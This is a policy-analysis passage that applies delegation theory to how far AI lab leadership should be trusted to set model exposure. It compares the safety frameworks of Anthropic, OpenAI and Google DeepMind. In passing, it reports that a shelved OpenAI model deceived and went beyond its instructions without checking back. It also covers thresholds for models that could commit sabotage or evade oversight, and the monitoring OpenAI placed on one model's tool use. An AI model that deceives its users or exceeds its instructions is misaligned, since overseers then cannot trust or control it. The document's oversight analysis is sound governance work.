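Outside access, safeguards and in-house use can vary separately, so a single number does not fully describe exposure. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, analyzes two independent decisions, each much like the one in the running example. The principal does better by letting the agent go higher on one decision in exchange for going lower on the other than by capping each separately. Even with a bias of 1/2 or more, where separate limits would leave the agent no discretion, the principal can fix the sum of the two decisions and let the agent choose the split.

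When there are several dimensions, the cap on each one can therefore be higher, provided the limits on the others tighten in return. OpenAI's rule that stronger safeguards permit wider deployment is one such trade. The argument works only if the limits cover every dimension that matters. A cap on outside release does not limit heavy in-house use, so leadership could shift exposure there.

The benchmark also assumes that the public knows how likely each state is. Nobody knows how often future models will be dangerous. If more capable models tend to be riskier, and safeguards don't keep up, the states that justify wide release become rarer and the cap should fall, as it did from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example with a sloping likelihood. (A cap that depends on a test result could respond to each model separately, if the public can trust the test.)

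He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, study a principal who has no idea which states are likely and judges each rule by the state in which it does worst. Among fixed rules, they find that full discretion is optimal for biases up to 1/2 and that no discretion is optimal above that. In the running example, however, the cap of 0.8 has a worst-case loss of 0.04, the same as full discretion, and any lower cap does worse. So a public that knew nothing about the odds could still choose the 0.8 cap without making its worst case any worse.

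He et al. improve on fixed rules by choosing the limits at random. The agent can always take one low default, can never take decisions just above it, and may sometimes choose from a higher range whose ends vary. By their formula, this reduces the worst loss only from 0.04 to 0.0393 when the bias is 0.2, but from 0.25 to about 0.17 when the bias is 0.5. Jia assumes instead that the principal knows nothing about the distribution except the average state, and finds that a randomly drawn cap beats every fixed one. A government is unlikely to set safety limits at random. The more usable result is that a larger bias still shifts the caps downward, so the case for tightening still holds even when the odds are largely unknown.

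The assumption of symmetric losses probably matters most. Squared distance treats exposure that is 0.2 too high as no worse than exposure that is 0.2 too low. That is hard to believe for the gravest risks, since a developer can widen access later but can't recall published weights or undo an epidemic. Suppose an overshoot costs the public k times as much as an undershoot of the same size. Repeating the earlier calculation gives a best cap of

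c = 1 − b√k,

for biases up to 1/(1 + √k). With b = 0.2, a k of 4 lowers the cap from 0.8 to 0.6, and a k of 9 lowers it to 0.4. At a k of 16, leadership loses all discretion and exposure stays at 0.2. The averaging test changes to match. In the more general form that Amador and colleagues give in *Generalized Delegation*, the cap belongs where a little more exposure would do the public as much good as harm, averaged over the states in which it binds.

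In other cases, an undershoot could do more harm than an overshoot. A model that finds software flaws, for example, might help defenders repair them before attackers discover them, so withholding it could be the worse mistake. If an overshoot does only a quarter as much harm as an undershoot, the cap rises to 0.9. Leadership with the same bias throughout may therefore deserve a low cap where a model could help someone build a biological weapon and a much higher one where it mainly helps defenders.

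## Estimating leadership's lean toward release

Every cap in the running example depends on b, leadership's bias toward release, which nobody can observe. Even leadership may not know its own bias, since people who gain from a release can easily persuade themselves that it is safe. An outsider can still estimate a rough range for b.

When no limit binds, leadership chooses an exposure of θ + b, so the bias b is the exposure it chose minus the exposure an informed public would have wanted. The chosen exposure is fairly visible, but the public's preferred exposure has to come from an assessor who knows what leadership knows and doesn't share its incentives. If the assessor would have limited a model's exposure to 0.5 and leadership released it at 0.7, b is about 0.2. Any one comparison could be wrong because the assessor may have misjudged the model, but an average over many releases would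 be more reliable.

Few people are in a position to make these comparisons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Their judgments could eventually supply the second number. Until then, an estimate has to rest on leaders' incentives and on how leaders have acted when a model looked dangerous.

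### Pressures in both directions

Revenue raises b, since customers don't pay for a model they can't use. Anthropic sells largely to businesses and developers who plan around predictable releases, as Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). The company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

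Compute commitments probably also push leadership toward release, though they are hard to quantify. A developer that has reserved computing capacity generally pays for it whether or not it has a new model to sell. The Harvard Law Review's warning about profit-focused "superstakeholders" also applies, because AI companies depend on large technology firms for resources.

Anthropic now also has a share price to protect. Its stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rivals add to the pressure, because a developer that waits a few months may lose its lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

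Liability lowers b. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harms they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation, but he doesn't think liability alone is enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth. A disaster costing ten times the company's value would hurt its owners no more than one that just bankrupted it. Liability therefore does least to reduce b for the largest harms.

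Reputation matters most in hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

The company's mission may also lower b. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, and that in some cases circumstances leave it no choice.

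Staff pressure restrains leadership and is also evidence about its bias, because employees know much of what leadership knows. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the matter said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

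This is probably the best available sign that b is above zero, but it gives no estimate of b's size. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Some insiders also thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. That disagreement is partly about θ, the true state of the models, and only partly about what each side wants.

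### How much of the bias comes from competition

Part of b is ordinary commercial bias, since a company with no rivals would still want to sell its products. The rest is competitive, because a rival may release first. A law that bound every developer equally could remove much of the competitive part while leaving the commercial part unchanged. If each part were 0.1, the best cap would be 0.8 for a company facing unrestrained rivals and 0.9 if the law removed all of the competitive part.

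The competitive part may not be bias. Commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argued that if things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when another company does, stopping alone is a bad bet. If those numbers are right, an informed public would also want Anthropic to keep up, and its haste belongs in θ rather than b.

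But any leadership can make this argument, and they can't all be the safest. Self-interest also tends to distort a company's belief that it is more cautious than its competitors. It seems wiser to count most of the competitive part as bias unless someone outside the company confirms the comparison. Some people inside the industry appear to think that competition is a large part of the problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a letter in which AI workers asked for more than an employer could provide, namely government support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

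### When OpenAI held back

In the running example, θ is never below 0, so a leadership that freely chooses an exposure of 0.1 can't have a bias above 0.1. Taken literally, the example implies that a single shelved model is enough to show that the bias is tiny, but actual cases are harder to interpret.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, OpenAI described strengthening its safeguards after early signs of its Astra model's hacking ability and a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it launched the model, by then rated Critical, as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

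On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

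OpenAI's leadership cancelled a flagship product shortly before its launch, so it evidently does not release everything it builds. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, though, because the company still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before, as Gangwar notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

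Few businesses want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a leadership that cared only about profit might also have shelved this model. Withholding a model is the strongest evidence about b when the harm would have fallen on people who are not customers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability poses that kind of danger. Its safeguards may have been good enough to justify the release, so the contrast doesn't prove a large bias, but it makes the shelving weaker evidence of a small one.

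Outside pressure may have played a part. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies faced new demands for accountability. According to Davis's (2026) short summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI would use the same base model for further research. If so, the decision did not eliminate exposure.

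### When Anthropic held back

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. He also said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

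Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which delayed some launches, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Rojas adds that Anthropic limited full internal use of one frontier model pending more tests. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

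The release pause is better evidence of a low bias toward release than OpenAI's shelving, because misuse classifiers mostly protect people other than the customer. The training delay also set Anthropic back. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost work equals about twelve weeks at the old pace, which supports Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial".

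How much Anthropic gave up is hard to measure, however. Its existing models stayed on sale, and it had released the newest two only three weeks earlier. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be spending the time and computing power on later stages of training. Another replied that if the company were using a public statement like this as cover for racing ahead, someone would probably blow the whistle. An outsider would need Anthropic's earlier training schedule to settle the question.

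Shares rose about 7% at the open after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. If markets regularly rewarded restraint like this, the share price would lower b. But a decision that makes shareholders richer is also harder to call a sacrifice of their interests. One day's trading is weak evidence for either view, particularly because unconfirmed rumors had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

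Just before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic races toward superintelligence to set an example, and that the example is still "woefully inadequate". A critic who agrees could accept every measure in the announcement as sincere and still conclude that b is large.

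Before the announcement, Anthropic told Mills in reply that it may "hold back even when it costs us". A spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is a fair point about both companies' decisions. A leadership can look restrained about release while using its most powerful models heavily in its own research.

These cases don't by themselves show that b is small, for two further reasons. First, the public might want some models never to exist, which would put θ below zero. Leadership with a bias of 0.3 would then choose an exposure of only 0.1 for a model with θ = −0.2. Second, leadership held back models or capabilities that worried it, whereas the best cap depends on how it behaves with models it is eager to release. With b at 0.2, the cap binds only when θ is above 0.6. Leadership could be careful with models that worry it and still release ordinary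 ones too widely.

Restraint now may also be a poor guide to restraint later. A commenter called Afterimage did not expect Amodei to announce a fake pause, since that would throw away trust for a very minor gain, but made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. On this view, b would be largest in those months, when a mistake would matter most.

### Fourteen days or sixty

Anthropic's waiting period gives a more direct look at competitive pressure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving future models. Constantin reports that Amodei called this an experiment that might get longer, and that it came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. For legislation, he proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

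The same person is discussing the same risk in the same essay, and the most obvious difference is whether rivals would also have to wait. The gap of 46 to 76 days is therefore a rough measure of how much caution he thinks Anthropic can't exercise alone. The competitive stakes make this plausible, since a company with a three-month lead would lose two-thirds of it by waiting 60 days but less than a sixth by waiting 14.

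The gap could also have other causes. Asking for a strict law commits a company to little until a legislature passes it, and someone who expects lawmakers to bargain may ask for more than he wants. A long wait might suit a company that is ahead, because it would slow its rivals as well. The company could reasonably start with a short trial to find the practical problems. The two rules may also cover different models, since Nolan describes the legal proposal as applying to "significantly more powerful" ones.

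Converting days into units of b is harder still. Suppose exposure means the share of a model's first year in which Anthropic may use it for this research. Exposure is then 0.96 with a 14-day wait and 0.84 with a 60-day wait, a gap of about 0.13. The gap between a 14-day and a 90-day wait is 0.21. But if only the first 90 days count, because the company will soon have a better model, the gap between 14 and 60 days is 0.51. The competitive part of the bias is probably not negligible, but its size depends heavily on how long a new model remains useful for research.

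None of these figures includes the commercial part of b, because they compare Amodei's conduct with his own proposal, not with what the public would want. An informed public might prefer a wait much longer than 90 days, or a shorter one if it placed enough value on the medical or scientific progress lost by waiting.

### One cap when the bias is unknown

A public that can't measure b might try to make leadership reveal it. In *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, Noam Tanner studies a principal who offers an agent a menu of delegation sets. The agent knows its own bias and picks a set. It then learns the state, which is unrelated to its bias, and makes a decision that the set allows.

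A menu of two caps would fail because every leadership would take the higher one. The principal can discourage more biased leaderships from taking the higher cap by excluding middle levels of exposure from that option. For example, one option might allow low and high exposure but nothing between, while the other allows only a moderate range. A less biased leadership takes the first option because it wants to be able to choose low exposure when the state is bad. A more biased leadership has little use for low exposure and wants the middle levels, so it takes the second.

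However, a gap makes the less biased agent's decisions more variable without changing their average. This variability hurts the principal more when its utility is more concave, meaning that the harm from an extra error grows faster as errors get larger. Tanner finds that when the principal's utility is sufficiently concave, the best policy is one cap for everyone rather than a menu, regardless of the number of possible biases or their probabilities. With less concave utility, a menu does better. At the extreme, where the loss equals the distance from the ideal, a gap doesn't hurt the principal at all.

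Squared losses appear to be concave enough in the running example. Suppose b is either 0.1 or 0.4 and the shared cap is 0.7. Raising the cap to 0.9 for the less biased leadership would reduce the public's expected loss under that leadership by about 0.007. The more biased leadership, if it measures its own loss in the same way, would gain about 0.073 by claiming the same terms. A gap of width g adds g³/12 to each party's loss. A gap that removed the more biased leadership's gain would therefore add at least as much to the public's loss whenever the less biased leadership chose that option, which is more than ten times the reduction from the higher cap.

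The best single cap then follows from the earlier calculation, averaged over the possible biases:

c = 1 − √(average of b²).

Squaring gives large biases extra weight, so uncertainty about b makes the cap slightly stricter than the average bias would.

A law should therefore not offer looser limits to developers who describe themselves as more careful, since every developer would then claim to be. Tanner's result concerns biases that the principal can't observe, so it doesn't rule out different caps if embedded evaluators produce good evidence about particular companies. Giving looser limits to companies that publicly hold back releases would be riskier, because companies could stage hold-backs that sacrifice little.

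### Low, middle and high values

The available evidence supports little more than a range for b. Zero looks too low, given what employees fear and how much shorter Anthropic's own waiting period is than the one its chief executive wants in law. A value of 0.5 or more looks too high, because a leadership that biased would freely choose an exposure below 0.5 only if θ were negative, and both companies have kept models well below 0.5.

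| Estimate | b | How one would have to read the evidence | Best cap | Cap if a law removed half the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | The hold-backs were costly and typical of leadership's decisions | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.2 | The hold-backs were sincere but fairly cheap, and competition matters | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.4 | The employees' fears are justified, and leadership holds back mainly when it costs little | 0.6 | 0.8 |

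The last column rests on a guess that competition accounts for half the bias. All the caps also assume that too much exposure is no worse than too little. If too much is four times as bad, the low and middle caps fall to 0.8 and 0.6, and the high estimate leaves leadership no discretion, with exposure fixed at about 0.33.

The middle value is based on judgment, not measurement, but the running example can reasonably keep it. Someone who thought all three values equally likely would set a single cap of about 0.74.

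## Extracting what each framework permits

Delegation theory works with sets of permitted decisions, while each of the three main safety frameworks is about twenty pages of prose. Comparing a framework with the cap of 0.8 in the running example requires first rewriting the framework as a list of what leadership may do.

### The procedure

Developers revise these documents often, so the first step is to establish which edition is in force. At the start of December 2026, the latest are still version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's and version 2 of OpenAI's. OpenAI's is the most likely to change soon because the company is already rewriting it. Most of it dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

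For every threshold in the current edition, the reader then records four things:

1. The limit, as a single line: if this capability, then at most this exposure. Exposure works like a ladder here, running from training, through use inside the company and access for selected outsiders, to general access and published weights. Most frameworks allow the next rung once certain safeguards are in place, so the line should name them.
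2. The verb, and whom it applies to.
3. What counts as an adequate safeguard. This may be a named control, a test score or an argument that satisfies somebody.
4. What the text leaves unlimited, such as training or in-house use.

How far a provision binds the company depends on its verb. "Must", "require" and "only after" set limits. "Will" makes a promise, though often only to do some work rather than to hold anything back. "Expect", "aim" and "strive" express hopes, and a company that falls short of them has broken no commitment. In version 2, for instance, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Astra reached that threshold in September 2026, apparently with version 2 still in force, which would have been a breach if OpenAI had written "will".

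OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity shows how the procedure works. A model crosses it if, for example, it can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then requires security controls for the model, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment (the model itself doing harm) before large-scale use inside the company. The extracted line is therefore that a model able to automate such attacks may be used only in-house and at small scale until both kinds of safeguard are in place. OpenAI uses the verb "require" and judges adequacy by a "High standard", which it illustrates with examples but does not define. Training and small-scale in-house use remain free, apart from the security controls.

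A framework's detailed clauses are a better guide to what it permits than the summary at the front, which can be stricter. For example, the introduction to OpenAI's framework rules out deploying any model above a High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. But the table of thresholds requires only security controls for High self-improvement capability.

### Anthropic's policy, version 3.4

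Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. A third threshold covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.

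The fourth threshold is automated research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also meet the threshold if automation could plausibly explain much of the doubling and further acceleration looked likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so a ninefold yearly gain would become an 81-fold gain. Since July, Anthropic has specified that a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

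Cybersecurity is missing from the list. A model's hacking ability could match that of OpenAI's Astra without crossing any threshold in Anthropic's policy, so the policy would not limit the model's exposure. Anthropic has other rules, including a usage policy, but they are not part of this delegation set.

The column of company plans contains one fairly firm limit. For models that could help make known weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Outsiders can use those first classifiers as a fixed point of comparison, and general access with weaker ones would clearly fall short. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers. For models that could help develop new weapons, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

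The plans for the other two thresholds limit exposure much less. Where sabotage is plausible, Anthropic promises to describe its systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. Where research is automated, it promises ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. This work is useful, but neither plan requires Anthropic to keep a model in-house until the work is finished.

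Even the word "will" in this column needs to be traced to its source because, according to a footnote, the column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic sets out many of those plans in its nonbinding Frontier Safety Roadmap. For safeguards described in a Risk Report, the company promises either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy changes, while trying hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk.

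The recommendations for the whole industry are far stricter. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a malicious insider with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require controls on every employee, including the chief executive. A reader who mistook this column for commitments would conclude that Anthropic limits its leadership more tightly than any other developer does.

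Only two duties in the policy expressly require Anthropic to delay a model. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold, and both depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
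- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

Under a third provision, if a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but would not necessarily delay anything. The policy does not expressly require a delay for either weapons threshold, though its promise to apply protections implies that a release should wait until they are in place.

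These duties may already apply. Constantin reports that Anthropic said, some weeks before its November announcement, that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. If so, the capability condition is met, and whether the duties bind depends on the conditions about competitors.

### The freedom to pause

In version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, Anthropic added that these duties do not stop it from holding back in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer even where the policy doesn't require it. Anthropic called the change mostly a clarification. It was sensible, because readers could otherwise have taken the listed scenarios as the only grounds for a pause.

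Theory supports leaving this side open, because a floor on exposure harms the public when leadership already leans toward release. If some rule in the running example, perhaps a promise to investors, stopped leadership from going below 0.4, the public's average loss across all states under the 0.8 cap would rise from 0.0293 to 0.04. This equals the loss under full discretion, so the floor would cancel the cap's entire benefit.

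The freedom to pause is no substitute for a cap, though. "Strongly consider" creates no duty, and a leadership with a positive bias will use the freedom less often than the public would like. The statement permits both a delay like Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining in November and going ahead on schedule.

### OpenAI's framework, version 2

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It calls the lower threshold for each "High", but the limits differ. A model with High biological capability must stay in-house until there are strong safeguards against misuse. High cyber capability also restricts large-scale in-house use. A model has High self-improvement capability if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. This triggers only security controls, and once they are in place, OpenAI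 can immediately use the model heavily for AI research.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" for all three until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its face, this is the strictest clause in the three frameworks, because it stops training as well as release. But the halt ends when OpenAI specifies the standard, and version 2 sets no minimum for what the standard must include. After that, the general rule requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development as well as at release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

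OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much room that leaves. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused the in-house work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it broadly on 3 September. OpenAI presumably treated its new controls as the missing standard, which the wording allows. So the clause may have slowed development, but it didn't require a complete stop that outsiders could have verified.

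Everything else depends on the meaning of "sufficiently minimize". For each safeguard, OpenAI's staff choose how to measure how well it works and what score it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the model's capability, the possible harms, the evidence on safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI gives examples of useful evidence, such as how often hired attackers succeed and how quickly staff fix a known way around the safeguards, but attaches no numbers to them. Monitoring should catch malicious users before they do harm on an "unacceptable scale", within an "acceptable time frame". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the group's question as whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

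The security controls for High models are much more concrete. They include multi-factor authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and staff on call around the clock. An auditor could check most of these. An auditor could also check whether OpenAI had followed its process for judging misuse safeguards, but would struggle to show that leadership had reached the wrong conclusion.

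OpenAI's framework leaves much outside its limits. It counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so it doesn't cover smaller disasters. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of tracked capabilities in version 2. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are now a research category. OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards for them in consultation with the US government but sets no cap on exposure.

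OpenAI's internal practice has since become stricter than its framework. In August, the company began monitoring Astra whenever it is used with tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

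OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, in-house deployment and external deployment in turn. Limits on the first two would fill the largest gaps in version 2. Until OpenAI puts them in a binding document, leadership can relax them without amending the framework, so they tell a reader about its current choices more than about its permitted ones. (A separate compliance document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal requirements.)

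### Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1

Google DeepMind has five critical levels. Three concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, a level the company calls exploratory. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

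The lower tier has two tracked levels. One covers models that give less help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks than those in the tier above. The other covers models that understand their own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out their undermining human control.

Google DeepMind's firmest commitment is to deploy a model at any of these levels externally "only after" an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level, the body must also consider a safety case, which is an assessable argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. For a tracked level, a risk assessment is enough. In form, this is a real limit on discretion, because the company can't release a model by default without a decision.

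In substance, the cap depends on what counts as "acceptable". Google DeepMind considers its safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, which is nearly circular. Its staff may consider how well the safeguards work, how large the deployment is, how often people have attempted similar misuse and, for misuse risks, what other public models can do. The company also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It gives no figure for acceptable risk or for how much harm counts as severe.

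The security rules look more exact, but they are worded as recommendations. Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organization RAND that rates how well a developer protects a model's weights. It recommends level 2+, which adds defenses against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for the three misuse levels. It recommends level 3 for models that have accelerated AI research and level 4 for models that can automate it. For level 4, the company adds that the measure "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

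A model meets the security requirement if its protection reaches the recommended level, or if the company otherwise judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It also meets the requirement if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, so the requirement may permit the company to make the weights available to anyone.

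For misuse, deployment safeguards apply only to external release, so in-house use and further development require only adequate security. Google DeepMind is stricter about AI research and misalignment, where the internal body must also approve high-risk in-house uses, such as building the company's own security systems or automating AI research. OpenAI's High self-improvement threshold has no comparable requirement. Small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, can skip the usual capability assessment if the internal body accepts the risk.

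Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent to OpenAI's requirement to halt. It implies that a critical-level model with inadequate security should not be developed further, but the company decides at the time what counts as adequate.

### The limits side by side

| Trigger | Limit on exposure | Strength of the wording | What is left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with known or new chemical or biological weapons | Access with protections at least as strong as today's | "Will", though the company may report some changes instead of avoiding them | Training and in-house use |
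| Anthropic: systems capable of sabotage | None; the company describes the risk | "Will" report | All levels of exposure |
| Anthropic: automated research | None, except delay in two cases that depend on rivals | "Will delay", under conditions | Everything outside those two cases |
| OpenAI: High biological or chemical capability | In-house use until misuse safeguards are ready | "Require" | Training and in-house use, with security controls |
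| OpenAI: High cyber capability | Small-scale in-house use until safeguards are ready | "Require" | Training and small-scale in-house use, with security controls |
| OpenAI: High self-improvement capability | None beyond security controls | "Require" | In-house use for AI research at any scale |
| OpenAI: any Critical capability | No further development until a standard exists, then only with sufficient safeguards | "Halt", then "must" | What the standard contains |
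| Google DeepMind: critical level for misuse | In-house use until an internal body accepts the risk and a safety case | "Only after" for release, "recommend" for security | In-house use and development, with adequate security |
| Google DeepMind: critical level for AI research | Lower-risk in-house use until the same approval | "Only after" for release, "recommend" for security | Development, with adequate security |
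| Google DeepMind: tracked levels | As for the matching critical level, without a safety case | "Only after" for release | As for the matching critical level |

Other developers set different limits, and METR stresses that each policy reflects its developer's own approach to risk. Meta's 2025 framework is the easiest to write as a delegation set. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one of its listed catastrophes, keep a model in-house if it gave significant help toward one, and release models below that level. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it can't sufficiently mitigate a risk. Amazon's framework focuses on deployment and rules out releasing models above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework has the most measurable limit, that a deployed system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted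 requests. Outsiders could test that figure, although a low rate on a set of test questions doesn't guarantee a low risk of catastrophe.

### What a duty to explain can do

Several entries in the table amount to a duty to explain, and Anthropic relies on such duties the most. They do not change the delegation set, because leadership may still choose any exposure, but they could change what it chooses if a riskier decision needs a more embarrassing explanation. Delegation theory normally excludes payments tied to the decision, but public criticism can act somewhat like a payment, penalizing leadership without transferring anything to anyone else.

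In the running example, suppose that leadership's loss is the squared distance from its own ideal exposure, θ + b, plus a price p for each unit of exposure. Its best choice is then

θ + b − p/2.

If b is 0.2 and p is 0.1, leadership overshoots by 0.15 instead of 0.2 in every state. The public's loss falls from 0.04 to 0.0225, below the 0.0293 under the best cap. A modest price can beat a well-chosen cap because it restrains leadership in every state, while the cap does so in only 40% of them.

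This works only if the burden rises with exposure. Anthropic must produce regular Risk Reports whatever it releases, so much of the burden of producing them gives leadership no reason to hold back. It must also produce a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analyzed. If it finds that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to produce the analysis, and staff may already be using the model heavily by then.

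Some of the required content could do Anthropic more harm. The company must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and it must acknowledge significant risks even when rivals' models pose similar ones. Outside reviewers could make evasive answers more damaging, but the policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Leadership can also act before the review is finished. Leadership therefore probably faces some penalty, but no one has measured it, and it depends on whether customers, regulators and staff read the reports and react.

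### How vague standards widen the permitted set

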